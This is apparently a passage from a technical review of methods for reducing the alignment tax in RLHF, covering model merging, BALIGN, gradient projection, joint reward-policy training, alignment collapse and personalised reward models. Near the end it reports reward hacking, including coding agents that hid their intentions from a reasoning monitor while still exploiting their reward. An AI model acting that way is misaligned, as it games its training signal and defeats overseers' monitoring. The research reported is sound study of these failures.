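*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) compared seven pretrained models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 families with their released instruction-tuned versions. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question, accuracy rose for some models and fell for others, but calibration got much worse for all seven. The pretrained Gemma 3 12B was right 42.4% of the time, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.02. The instruction-tuned version was right 39.8% of the time with an ECE of 0.53, which means its average confidence was about 93%.

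They then merged each pair of models at nine ratios. The table gives results for Gemma 3 12B, where $w$ is the instruction-tuned model's share of the merge. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions such as a minimum word count. MATH here includes only the hardest competition problems in that benchmark, and a higher ToxiGen score means less toxic text.

| $w$ | MMLU-Pro (%) | ECE on MMLU-Pro | IFEval (%) | MATH (%) | ToxiGen |
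|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pretrained) | 42.4 | 0.02 | 19.4 | 16.3 | 43.2 |
| 0.4 | 44.3 | 0.22 | 40.7 | 38.8 | 43.3 |
| 0.9 | 41.4 | 0.43 | 76.2 | 55.1 | 58.2 |
| 1 (instruction-tuned) | 39.8 | 0.53 | 77.1 | 55.8 | 86.4 |

At $w = 0.4$ the merged model is more accurate on MMLU-Pro than either parent and has less than half the calibration error of the instruction-tuned parent. Seven of the nine merges beat both parents, so the improvement doesn't depend on this particular ratio. Hu and colleagues found the same on other tests. A merge of Llama 3.1 8B at $w = 0.7$ answered 33.0% of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly, compared with 31.5% and 29.1% for its parents.

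Hu and colleagues call such merges "sweet spots", but the merges do well on only some of the benchmarks. The merge that did best on MMLU-Pro lost nearly half of the model's ability to follow instructions and about a third of its mathematics score. Merging at $w = 0.9$ avoids almost all of those losses but also removes most of the benefit, and the ToxiGen score still drops by 28 points. The Qwen merges scored 57.8 to 59.3 on ToxiGen, slightly below the pretrained model's 60.3, although Hu and colleagues say that no merged model is less safe than the pretrained one.

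In this study, instruction tuning means everything the developers did after pretraining, so the results can't show how much of the overconfidence came from RLHF. *EpiCaR* (2026) uses the same kind of merging as a baseline for a method that trains a model to be calibrated.

### Choosing which preferences to train on

Kim, Lian and colleagues present BALIGN in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*. The method leaves DPO unchanged and discards the comparisons most likely to harm general capability. It gives each pair of responses a risk score based on three features.

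One quantity BALIGN uses is the reference margin, which is the average log-probability per token that the starting model gives the chosen response, minus the same average for the rejected one. If the margin is large and positive, the model already prefers the chosen response and has little to learn from the pair. If it is large and negative, the model strongly prefers the rejected response, and learning from the pair means reversing that preference. BALIGN penalises both cases, and for Llama it penalises positive margins three times as heavily.

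The difference in length matters because of how DPO adds up evidence. Let $r_w$ and $r_l$ be the average change per token in the log-probability of the chosen and rejected responses since training began, $\bar r$ the mean of the two, $\Delta\ell$ the difference in length and $\bar\ell$ the mean length. The margin that DPO tries to increase is then

$$m = \bar r\,\Delta\ell + (r_w - r_l)\,\bar\ell.$$

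If the chosen response has 300 tokens, the rejected one has 100, and training has raised the log-probability of every token in both by 0.01, the margin is $0.01\times 200 = 2$, all of it from the first term. The DPO loss falls even though the policy hasn't learned to favour anything in the chosen response over the rejected one. When the two responses are equally long, only the second term remains, and it reflects a difference between the responses themselves.

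The last feature is how similar the pair's vocabulary is to that of a sample of general-capability data. Kim and colleagues argue that training on similar text changes the same parameters and so interferes with what the model already knows.

To test the features one at a time, the researchers sorted Anthropic's comparisons by each risk score, divided them into fifths, and trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct separately on each fifth. Each table cell shows the average points lost across five capability benchmarks, followed by the points gained in preference accuracy.

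| Fifth of the data | Reference margin | Length difference | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest risk | 0.08 / 3.33 | 0.38 / 3.20 | 0.95 / 3.80 |
| Second | 0.37 / 3.46 | 0.82 / 2.95 | 1.43 / 3.93 |
| Third | 0.52 / 4.02 | 1.77 / 2.26 | 0.73 / 3.42 |
| Fourth | 0.84 / 3.33 | 1.35 / 3.20 | 0.84 / 2.61 |
| Highest risk | 3.48 / 1.75 | 2.19 / 3.12 | 0.85 / 1.67 |

The fifth of pairs with the most extreme reference margins did over four times as much damage as any other fifth, and the model learned the least from it. Similarity did not predict forgetting at all, which counts against the argument about shared parameters. However, the most similar pairs produced the smallest gain in preference accuracy.

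BALIGN adds the three scores and keeps the 5% of pairs with the lowest total. The next table lists the change in capability first and the change in preference accuracy second, both in points.

| Training data | Llama, helpfulness | Llama, harmlessness | Qwen, helpfulness | Qwen, harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | −5.35 / +3.76 | −5.42 / +8.67 | −2.31 / +3.33 | −1.49 / +8.06 |
| Random 5% | −2.09 / +3.16 | −1.08 / +7.00 | −1.13 / +1.92 | −0.70 / +3.46 |
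| BALIGN's 5% | −0.86 / +4.61 | −0.93 / +10.82 | −0.38 / +3.39 | −0.13 / +8.37 |

Much of the protection comes from using less data, regardless of how it is chosen. For Llama, training on a random 5% of the data avoided 61% of the capability loss in helpfulness training and 80% in harmlessness training. Every run made three passes through its data in batches of 128, so training on all the helpfulness pairs took about 1,030 updates, while training on 5% of them took about 50. Stopping the full run early might have had a similar effect, but Kim and colleagues don't report trying it.

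BALIGN's advantage over the random subset in preserving general capability is less certain. In Llama's helpfulness training, the advantage was 1.23 points, and nearly nine tenths of that came from the programming benchmark HumanEval, where BALIGN's model solved nine more of the 164 problems. The random subset did better on IFEval. BALIGN's advantage in preference accuracy is clearer, especially for harmlessness, where it was 3.8 points for Llama and 4.9 for Qwen on about 2,300 test pairs.

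This accuracy is weak evidence of whether people would like the model's answers. It is the share of test pairs in which the policy gives the chosen response a higher total log-probability than the rejected one. Total log-probability tends to fall as responses get longer, so the measure partly reflects which response is shorter. No human or automated judge evaluated the trained models' responses.

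### Removing the harmful part of each update

If an update that improves preference fit also makes the model worse at something else, training can remove the harmful part of the update. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with orthogonal gradient projection. Like Niu and colleagues' null-space method, the method is meant for safety training.

The method first computes the gradient of the model's loss on a few small sets of general data. It turns these gradients into perpendicular unit vectors $u_1, \dots, u_m$ and subtracts from the safety gradient $g$ whatever lies along them:

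$$\tilde g = g - \sum_{j=1}^{m} (g\cdot u_j)\,u_j.$$

If a model has two parameters, a safety gradient of $(-3, 4)$ and a capability gradient of $(1, 0)$, an ordinary step of size $\eta$ changes the parameters by $(3\eta, -4\eta)$, which raises the capability loss by $3\eta$. A step of the same size using the projected gradient, $(0, 4)$, leaves the capability loss unchanged, to a first approximation, and lowers the safety loss by $16\eta$ instead of $25\eta$.

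Sun and colleagues prove that no other direction that leaves the capability losses unchanged reduces the safety loss faster. Any such direction is perpendicular to the capability gradients, so only the perpendicular part of $g$ affects how fast the safety loss falls, and it falls fastest in the direction opposite that part. But projection also removes changes that would improve capability. If the safety gradient were $(3, 4)$, an ordinary step would have lowered both losses, while projection would lower only the safety loss.

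The experiments used 10,000 prompts from a safety dataset. The preferred response was always a refusal written by GPT-4o mini, and the rejected one was the most unsafe answer in the data. Sun and colleagues used 200 helpful answers and 200 truthful ones to find the directions to protect, and recomputed the gradients every five steps of DPO. They also tested weight averaging, LoRA and replay on the same models. The table averages their results over four safety tests and six tests of knowledge, instruction following and similar abilities.

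| Training | Llama 3.1 8B: safety | Llama 3.1 8B: capability | Qwen2.5 7B: safety | Qwen2.5 7B: capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.7 | 49.3 | 55.8 | 56.9 |
| DPO | 72.9 | 40.4 | 72.6 | 55.3 |
| DPO, weight averaging | 70.2 | 48.5 | 63.3 | 56.2 |
| DPO, LoRA | 71.5 | 46.6 | 74.0 | 54.8 |
| DPO, replay | 56.5 | 50.0 | 60.9 | 56.0 |
| DPO, gradient projection | 73.8 | 49.2 | 78.9 | 56.5 |

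Projection gave the best balance on both models. For Llama, it recovered nearly all of a nine-point capability loss without lowering average safety, although results varied across the individual safety tests. On StrongReject, which measures how well a model resists being tricked into helping with harm, the projected model scored 85.9, compared with 97.7 for the plain DPO model.

The rival methods could probably have done better. Sun and colleagues report a single averaged model for each training run, while Lin and colleagues plot results across different averaging ratios. For replay, Sun and colleagues mixed in 10,000 general preference pairs instead of pretraining text. The preferred response in these pairs is usually a helpful answer, which may have directly counteracted the training to refuse.

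The paper's summary figure, "average gain", exaggerates small changes because it averages relative improvements. For Llama, a rise from 1.90% to 3.05% on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, counts as a 61% gain, while a rise from 56.6 to 85.9 on StrongReject counts as only 52%.

Supervised safety training cut Qwen's SimpleQA score from 3.33% to 0.79%. Projection brought it back to 3.44%, even when the protected directions were chosen using only 200 school mathematics problems. Those problems are very unlikely to contain the facts that SimpleQA tests, so the model had probably kept the knowledge and become less willing to answer.

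### What each method needs, and which comparisons exist

| Method | Extra data | Extra computing | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight averaging | None | Testing a few ratios | Weights before and after training |
| Averaging by layer | About 2,000 of the policy's own responses | A short search for the ratios | The same |
| Online merging | None | A merge at every step | Pretrained and supervised weights, and the optimiser |
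| Replay | Pretraining text or other general data | Grows with the amount replayed | The original data or a substitute |
| BALIGN | Samples of the abilities to protect | One pass of the starting model over the pairs, then much less training | The preference data |
| Gradient projection | A few hundred general examples | Regular extra gradients | The training code |

Sun and colleagues measured the training time for some of these methods. Supervised safety training took 1 hour 49 minutes on its own, 2 hours 56 minutes with projection and 4 hours 5 minutes with replay. Averaging would have added almost no time. All these methods require access to a model's weights or training process, so a customer who uses a closed model through a company's interface can't apply them.

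BALIGN and projection also require someone to choose which abilities to protect. Kim and colleagues tuned BALIGN's settings on held-out questions from the same five benchmarks they used to measure forgetting, so their results may overstate how well it protects other abilities. Averaging doesn't require choosing abilities in advance, which is an advantage when nobody knows what users will ask for.

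Weight averaging is the only method that has been compared directly with most of the others. It generally did better than replay, penalties and LoRA in Lin and colleagues' experiments, and worse than online merging in Lu and colleagues' and projection in Sun and colleagues'. Lu's and Sun's groups were each testing their own method, with averaging as a baseline. Kim and colleagues compared BALIGN only with other ways of selecting data. None of these studies compares BALIGN, online merging and projection with one another or combines them, although selection happens before training, projection during it and averaging afterwards.

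Most of the experiments used models of 8 billion parameters or fewer, and all of them fitted pooled preferences, which came from Anthropic's crowdworkers, GPT-4 as a ranker, or a developer who wants refusals. Fitting a single user would change which methods are practical. Averaging works on any pair of models, including a model tuned to one user and the model it started from, though merging models trained for different preferences raises separate questions. BALIGN keeps 5% of the preference pairs, which is about 2,200 of Anthropic's 43,835 helpfulness pairs but only five for a user who has made a hundred choices.

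## Experiments on training the reward model and the policy together

Averaging, replay and gradient projection change how the policy trains but not the reward it is trained to maximize. In ordinary RLHF, that reward comes from a reward model that developers train once and then freeze. The reward model is trained on comparisons between responses that an earlier model wrote, and the policy gradually stops writing responses like those.

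The formula for the ideal policy shows how far the policy's answers can shift from the reward model's training data. Suppose the reference model gives a very long answer 1% of the time, and the reward model scores such answers $4\beta$ higher than the rest. Training multiplies their odds by $e^4$, about 55, so they become 36% of the policy's answers. If the comparisons came from the reference model, very long answers made up only about 1% of the reward model's training data. If the reward model scores them too high, nothing during training corrects the error.

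Joint training keeps updating the reward model while the policy trains. These updates need information about the policy's new responses, and the quality of that information matters at least as much as how often the reward model is updated.

### How AIHF learns a reward and a policy at once

Standard RLHF uses human demonstrations only for supervised fine-tuning and comparisons only for the reward model. In *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024) fit the reward model to both, using a method they call Alignment with Integrated Human Feedback (AIHF).

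The objective has two levels. The upper level chooses the reward model's parameters $\theta$:

$$\max_{\theta}\; w\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{demo}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\big[\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w)-r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

The lower level defines $\pi_\theta$ as the best policy for that reward:

$$\pi_\theta = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

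Here $\pi_0$ is the initial policy and $w$ sets the weight of the demonstrations. A good reward model must predict people's comparisons, and the policy that maximises its reward must assign high probability to the demonstrations.

The first term looks hard to differentiate, because it depends on $\theta$ only through the optimal policy. But the exact solution gives $\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \log\pi_0(y\mid x) + r_\theta(x,y)/\beta - \log Z_\theta(x)$, and the gradient of $\log Z_\theta$ is an average over the policy's own responses. The gradient of the demonstration term is therefore

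$$\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim D_{\text{demo}}}\big[\nabla_\theta r_\theta(x,y)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta r_\theta(x,y')\big]\Big).$$

Li and colleagues leave out the constant $1/\beta$, which only rescales $w$. Each update raises the reward of a demonstration and lowers the reward of the policy's answer. If the policy starts to write long answers far more often than the demonstrators did, the updates lower the reward of long answers. Once the policy writes as the demonstrators do, the two changes cancel on average.

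This gradient does not depend on answer quality. When the policy produces a better answer than the demonstrator's, the update still lowers that answer's reward, and only the comparisons can raise it again.

The algorithm alternates between the two models:

1. Hold the reward model fixed and improve the policy, for example with PPO.
2. Draw a demonstration, a response from the current policy and a human comparison.
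3. Adjust the reward model to raise the demonstration above the policy's response and the preferred answer above the rejected one, then return to the first step.

Computing the exact gradient would require responses from a fully optimised policy at every round, which takes too much computation, so AIHF uses responses from the current policy. Li and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the average squared gradient shrinks like $1/\sqrt{K}$ over $K$ rounds. The procedure therefore approaches a point where small changes to the reward no longer help, though not necessarily the best such point.

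When $w = 0$, joint training reduces to ordinary RLHF, because the policy drops out of the upper level and developers can fit the reward first and optimise the policy afterwards. Replacing the reward with DPO's expression for it gives "Direct AIHF", which is the DPO loss plus $w$ times the log-likelihood of the demonstrations. This reduces to plain DPO when $w = 0$. A self-play version treats each demonstration as the preferred answer and the policy's own answer as the rejected one.

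### A worked example with two responses

Both approaches have simple solutions when there are only two possible responses, A and B. This example uses $\beta = 1$ and, for AIHF, an initial policy that gives A and B equally often. In the example, 90 of 100 demonstrations are A, but only one of five comparisons favours A.

In sequential RLHF, supervised fine-tuning gives A odds of 9 to 1. The reward model then learns a gap of $\log(0.2/0.8)$, which divides those odds by 4. This leaves A with odds of 2.25 to 1, or a probability of 0.69.

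Joint training fits one probability $p$ to all the data. If each demonstration and each comparison counts once, it maximises

$$90\log p + 10\log(1-p) + \log p + 4\log(1-p),$$

which gives $p = 91/105$, or 0.87. Changing the outcome of the five comparisons shows how much they matter to each method.

| Comparisons favouring A | Probability of A, sequential RLHF | Probability of A, joint training |
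|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 0.00 | 0.86 |
| 1 of 5 | 0.69 | 0.87 |
| 2 of 5 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.97 | 0.90 |

Sequential RLHF adds the reward estimated from demonstrations to the reward estimated from judgements, regardless of how much data supports each, so five judgements can overturn a hundred demonstrations. Joint training weights the two by the amount of data behind them. If demonstrators and judges share preferences and choose A with the same probability, pooling their data gives a more reliable estimate.

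The methods also differ when the data are plentiful and consistent. If 90% of demonstrations and 90% of comparisons favour A, sequential RLHF multiplies the two 9-to-1 odds and gives A about 99% of the time, while joint training gives it 90% of the time. A developer who wants the popular answer as often as possible might prefer sequential RLHF. AIHF's advantage in this example therefore depends partly on whether the goal is to reproduce human choice rates.

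### What the AIHF experiments compared

Li and colleagues first trained small open models called Pythia on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They used 10,000 of the dataset's preferred answers as demonstrations and scored the trained models' answers with a separate 7-billion-parameter reward model. The table gives the average scores for policies with 1 billion parameters.

| Comparisons used | DPO | RLHF | Direct AIHF | Self-play AIHF | AIHF |
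|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 1.17 |
| 10,000 | 0.47 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 1.19 |

AIHF with 5,000 comparisons beat RLHF with 10,000, by margins larger than the reported spread, which was at most 0.16. It also stayed closer to the supervised model in KL divergence. These scores measure only preference fit, so we can't tell from them whether joint training protected other abilities.

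The larger experiment tests general capability on six benchmarks, including ARC, which has science questions, and Winogrande, a test of common sense. It started from a supervised version of Mistral 7B and used about 61,000 comparisons and 208,000 demonstrations.

| Model | ARC | TruthfulQA | Winogrande | GSM8K | HellaSwag | MMLU | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised start | 54.7 | 43.0 | 77.3 | 39.9 | 82.2 | 59.7 | 59.5 |
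| "RLHF" (Zephyr-7B-β) | 59.6 | 55.2 | 77.8 | 33.5 | 84.2 | 59.8 | 61.7 |
| DPO | 62.8 | 53.2 | 79.4 | 39.2 | 85.1 | 59.4 | 63.2 |
| Direct AIHF | 61.2 | 60.0 | 79.0 | 39.8 | 85.7 | 60.0 | 64.3 |
| Self-play AIHF | 61.8 | 58.3 | 78.5 | 44.2 | 85.5 | 58.7 | 64.5 |
| AIHF | 63.9 | 58.4 | 79.2 | 40.6 | 86.2 | 60.2 | 64.8 |

AIHF scored above the starting model on all six benchmarks, so there is no sign of an alignment tax on them. But AIHF had little tax to remove, because Li and colleagues' DPO run lost only 0.7 points on GSM8K and 0.3 on MMLU and gained on the other four. More than half of AIHF's total advantage over DPO comes from TruthfulQA.

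The paper's RLHF row is misleading because the model it shows, Zephyr-7B-β, was trained with DPO and never had a separate reward model. It is the same public model that Lin and colleagues used for weight averaging. The researchers also didn't run AIHF as described, because their hardware couldn't run PPO at this size. Instead, the policy wrote several answers to each prompt, the reward model picked the best and worst, and the policy trained on that pair with DPO. The paper doesn't test the same procedure with a frozen reward model, so the 7B results can't separate the effect of updating the reward model from the effect of training on the policy's fresh answers.

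The variants without a separate reward model also came within half a point of full AIHF. Direct AIHF achieved about 70% of full AIHF's improvement over DPO. Its best result used a demonstration weight of 0.0001, and the average fell to 63.8 at 0.001 and 63.5 at 0.01. Plain DPO, which has a weight of zero, scored 63.2. Such a small weight seems unlikely to add a full point by itself, so other differences between the runs may explain some of the gain.

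### Joint updating or more data?

AIHF's reward model differs from a standard one in two ways, and its RewardBench scores reflect both. It keeps changing during policy training, and it learns from demonstrations that are not in the standard model's training data.

| Reward model | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only | 95.11 | 56.58 | 63.69 | 69.22 | 71.15 |
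| AIHF | 94.41 | 55.37 | 63.98 | 76.75 | 72.63 |

Nearly all of the change comes from a 7.5-point gain in reasoning, while both chat scores fell slightly. To measure how much of this required joint updates, one could compare the results with those from a reward model trained in advance on the same demonstrations, with the starting model's answers as the inferior ones. Li and colleagues report no such test.

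Li and colleagues' other experiments point to the data as a reason for AIHF's advantage over RLHF. In simulated robot control, the preferred runs for a hopping robot scored about 3,020 on average and the demonstrations about 3,560. A reward model that learns only from the comparisons is not trained on behaviour as good as the demonstrations, so RLHF is at a disadvantage whatever the order of training. In a test on film reviews, they used each method's reward model to score its final policy's reviews. AIHF's scores had nearly the same distribution as those of the true reward, but RLHF's did not. This test addresses the frozen-model problem most directly, but its demonstrations were also of higher quality than its comparisons.

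*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) includes a baseline that helps to separate the two explanations. The paper's method, R2M, feeds the policy's hidden states, the numbers that represent a response in the network's last layer, into the reward model. After each policy update, R2M trains a small part of the reward model on the responses it scored highest and lowest, treating them as preferred and rejected, so it needs no new human labels. One baseline instead trains the reward model on extra preference data before policy training and then freezes it. Another updates only the final scoring layer, using labels from the reward model's own earlier scores.

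All runs in the table used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several responses to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The dialogue column gives win rates adjusted for answer length.

| Reward model | Dialogue, Llama 3 8B (%) | Summaries, Pythia 2.8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 29.5 | 75.2 |
| Extra data, then frozen | 31.5 | 66.3 |
| Scoring layer updated on its own labels | 32.0 | 67.0 |
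| R2M | 35.6 | 81.0 |

In dialogue, R2M improved results about three times as much as extra data did, which is evidence that adapting the reward model to the policy helps in itself. But R2M also changes the information the reward model receives, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of updating alone. On summaries, the policy did eight points worse with simple updates to the reward model than with a frozen one, so frequent updates don't guarantee a better reward.

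### Cooper: correcting the reward model with an answer checker

Mathematics is a more reliable source of corrections. In *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025), the reward model takes a question, a reference answer and the policy's solution, and estimates whether the solution is correct. GRPO trains the policy on those estimates, using 16 solutions per question.

Cooper also uses Math-Verify, a program that extracts a solution's final answer and compares it with the reference. In one test, 345 of the 360 solutions it accepted were correct, but it missed 204 of the 549 correct solutions, often because it couldn't parse the format. Math-Verify is therefore poorly suited to judging every answer, but the solutions it accepts are reliable enough to use as examples. At each step, Cooper picks an accepted solution and has a second language model rewrite it to reach a wrong answer. Once Math-Verify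 confirms that the new answer is wrong, Cooper trains the reward model to score the original higher.

The table shows accuracy after training two small models with each kind of reward.

| Reward | Qwen2.5 1.5B: GSM8K | Qwen2.5 1.5B: MATH500 | Llama 3.2 1B: GSM8K | Llama 3.2 1B: MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 74.10 | 54.63 | 50.39 | 29.58 |
| Checking program alone | 76.44 | 57.55 | 56.56 | 34.20 |
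| Frozen reward model | 30.78 | 29.70 | 36.32 | 20.70 |
| Cooper | 77.02 | 58.05 | 57.14 | 34.88 |

With the frozen reward model, Qwen's accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, reached about 58% and then collapsed around step 120. Hong and colleagues describe a fall to below 52%, but their results table gives 29.70%. Both are below the untrained model's accuracy. Meanwhile, the average training reward climbed to nearly 1.0, the maximum, whereas in the Cooper run it stayed around 0.5.

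The frozen reward model was reasonably accurate by ordinary standards, judging 89.4% of solutions correctly on a standard test. The updated version stayed at about 89.7% throughout training. The two reward models led to very different policies despite having almost the same accuracy, since a fixed test is a poor measure of how a reward model judges the unusual solutions that a policy finds when searching for reward.

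Cooper's advantage over the checking program alone was only about half a point on MATH500. A developer who has such a program could use it without the second model. Joint training would be more useful where a checker covers only some of the answers, but Hong and colleagues tested it only on mathematics. The policies also trained on mathematics, so their scores don't show whether they kept their abilities outside it.

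### URPO: one model as writer and judge

*URPO* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) removes the separate reward model. It uses GRPO to train one language model to answer prompts and to score answers, with both tasks in the same batches.

The reward depends on the type of data. For mathematics and code, a program checks the answer. For preference data, the model scores several answers to a question, and its reward is Kendall's $\tau$, which measures how well the order of its scores matches the preference labels. This is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. If the model ranks four answers and reverses one of the six pairs, its reward is $(5-1)/6$, about 0.67. For open-ended prompts, the model writes eight answers and scores them itself, and those scores become the rewards. This self-scoring begins only after 100 training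 steps on the other two types of data.

The main baseline trains the policy with GRPO against a separate language model that was trained on the same preference data to score answers and then frozen. AlpacaEval measures preference fit, with GPT-4o as the judge. The mathematics score is the average of six tests, ranging from school problems to competition problems.

| Starting model | AlpacaEval, separate judge | AlpacaEval, URPO | Mathematics, separate judge | Mathematics, URPO |
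|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 42.24 | 44.84 | 32.66 | 35.66 |
| Qwen2.5 7B after supervised fine-tuning | 39.38 | 42.36 | 31.64 | 31.83 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36.77 | 39.25 | 39.75 | 39.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with extra reasoning training | 36.15 | 41.49 | 26.42 | 27.43 |

URPO improved preference fit every time, by between 2.5 and 5.3 points, and never lowered mathematics scores by more than 0.2 points. The three-point mathematics gain on Qwen2.5 did not recur. The method needs a capable starting model. Direct reinforcement learning on the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B was unstable and performance collapsed, so Lu and colleagues switched to a version with more reasoning training.

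Their tests of different data mixtures bear more directly on the alignment tax. Without mathematics and code data, the Qwen2.5 model still did well on AlpacaEval (43.11), but its GSM8K score fell from 82.71 to 72.63. With all three types of data, its GSM8K score rose to 91.96. Including mathematics in preference training thus prevented the loss, much as replay does. However, the mixture without mathematics and code also raised the MATH-500 score from 59.40 to 66.80, so the model hadn't become worse at mathematics in general.

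URPO's best-known figures come from two different runs. The AlpacaEval score of 44.84 belongs to the model trained on all three types of data. The RewardBench score of 85.15, against 83.55 for the separate judge, belongs to a model that trained without open-ended prompts, so it never scored its own answers for reward, and it reached only 31.43 on AlpacaEval. Its better judgement came from learning mathematics and code alongside preferences, and a developer could train a separate reward model on the same mixture. Lu and colleagues did not freeze a judge trained this way and use it to train a policy, so these results also don't separate the effect of joint updating from that of better data.

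### When the policy and the judge share errors

A model that learns from its own judgements can become more confident without becoming more accurate. If it answers a mathematics question eight times and gives the same wrong answer five times, a method that treats the majority answer as correct will reinforce the error and make the majority larger next time. *Co-RL* (2026) documents this problem in TTRL, whose labels became less accurate during training until performance collapsed. Having two different models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, supervise each other avoided the late decline, and both finished about 22 percentage points above TTRL on MATH-500. Two models from different developers are less likely to make the same mistake, although it is still possible.

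URPO's preference data come from outside the model, which gives it some protection. Without those data, it scored 62.39 on RewardBench, not far above the untrained model's 57.22. However, the scores it gives to open-ended answers still have no outside check.

*The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) relies more heavily on self-generated labels. Its method, SAVE, predicts the average reward for each prompt, then trains the reward model to raise the scores of responses above that average and lower the rest. If the reward model already overrates a response, this training increases the error. In practice, the average effect was positive but small. Accuracy across six reward-model benchmarks rose from 76.0% to 77.3%, and the resulting policy's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 51.7% to 54.2%.

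Iterative RLHF repeatedly retrains the reward model on fresh human labels of the policy's latest responses. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) argue in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* that this creates a feedback loop. The policy's responses become the reward model's next training data, but ordinary algorithms optimise the policy as if the reward model would never change. They call it "alignment collapse" when the policy exploits the reward model's errors and the resulting data reinforce those errors.

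Their remedy gives the policy a reason to avoid responses that retraining would mark down. Let $r$ be the predicted reward of a response and $U$ its true value. If the reward model takes one training step of size $\eta$ on this response to reduce its squared error, the prediction changes by approximately

$$-\eta\,(r-U)\,\lVert\nabla r\rVert^2.$$

The method, foresighted policy optimisation, adds a multiple of this change to the reward. Suppose one response has a predicted reward of 8 and a true value of 3, a second has 7 for both, and $\lVert\nabla r\rVert^2 = 10$ for each. With a multiplier of 0.05 in place of $\eta$, the first response's score falls by 2.5 to 5.5, below the second's, which stays at 7.

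The same formula shows that accurate labels normally correct an overrated response, so retraining entrenches errors only if something else goes wrong. In Gauthier and colleagues' simulations, collapse was most likely when the reward model was too simple to fit the true values of all responses at once. A larger reward model substantially improved ordinary iterative RLHF, even without the new method.

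The language-model experiment used a limited reward model in which only the final layer was trained. The policy was Llama 3.2 1B, and a frozen copy of a similar model supplied the preference labels. After 500 rounds, another language model compared the policies' answers to 817 TruthfulQA questions. One version of the correction won 440 comparisons against standard iterative RLHF and lost 256. That version used the source of the preference labels to help choose among candidate answers, which standard RLHF could not do. A version without this help, which estimated the correction from recent changes in the reward model, won 242, lost 201 and tied 374. Its win rate was 52.5%, counting each tie as half a win.

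These experiments compare corrected training with uncorrected training. None of them includes a frozen reward model, so they don't show that retraining the reward model made the policy worse than keeping it frozen would have. Theory and small simulations support the feedback loop more strongly than experiments on language models do.

A survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describes a broader version of the concern, in which policies and judges adapt to each other and end up with the same blind spots. It cites evidence that updating a reward model reduces overoptimisation only under some choices of update and data. It also describes coding agents that kept exploiting their reward but learned to hide their intentions once training penalised what a monitor could read in their reasoning.

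### From pooled preferences to one user

None of these experiments fitted the policy to a particular user's preferences. AIHF and URPO used pooled preference data, Cooper used correct answers, and the test of alignment collapse used one model's judgements. Learning a model of each user together with the policy is a separate problem.

The two-response example suggests that joint training could make personalisation harder. Suppose the 100 demonstrations came from other people and the five comparisons from one user, who chose B four times. The disagreement now reflects the user's preferences instead of noise. Sequential RLHF would give this user A 69% of the time, and joint training would do so 87% of the time, because the user's few choices carry little weight against the crowd's. Counting each demonstration as a twentieth of a comparison would lower the joint-training figure to $5.5/10$, or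 55%. A developer would have to choose that weight for each user, and a weight low enough to preserve real differences in taste would also keep more of the noise that pooling removes.

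## Tests of what personalised reward models lose

The most direct way to keep the majority's preferences from overriding one user's is to train a separate reward model on that user's choices alone. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such reward models still recognise safe answers and correct reasoning. It is the main attempt to measure the loss of these abilities, which it calls the "personalization tax".

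### Three sets of users, two of them simulated

The study used comparisons from three datasets. The first, P-SOUPS, comes from *Personalized Soups* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023), which used GPT-4 in place of human annotators. GPT-4 received two answers and one instruction, such as to choose the answer that an elementary school student could easily understand. The six instructions formed three opposed pairs: simple or expert-level, concise or very informative, and friendly or unfriendly. Combining one instruction from each pair gives eight possible personas, but Dong and colleagues count six users, who probably correspond to the six single instructions.

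The eight users in Personal-LLM are existing reward models, and the answer a model scores higher counts as that user's choice. Only the Reddit TL;DR data come from people. Dong and colleagues used the choices of the five annotators who had compared the most summaries of Reddit posts.

| | P-SOUPS | Reddit TL;DR | Personal-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 53,000 | 179,000 | 333,000 |
| Users | 6 | 5 | 8 |
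| Pairs with any disagreement | 100% | 49% | 87% |
| Pairs where at least 30% of users oppose the majority | 98% | 27% | 16% |
| How often the majority's choice matches a given user's | 51–59% | 81–87% | 33–93% |

The 30% threshold requires three dissenters among eight users but only two among five, so the fourth row makes TL;DR look more divided than Personal-LLM. The last row better indicates how much a shared reward model would get wrong.

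### Room for personalisation

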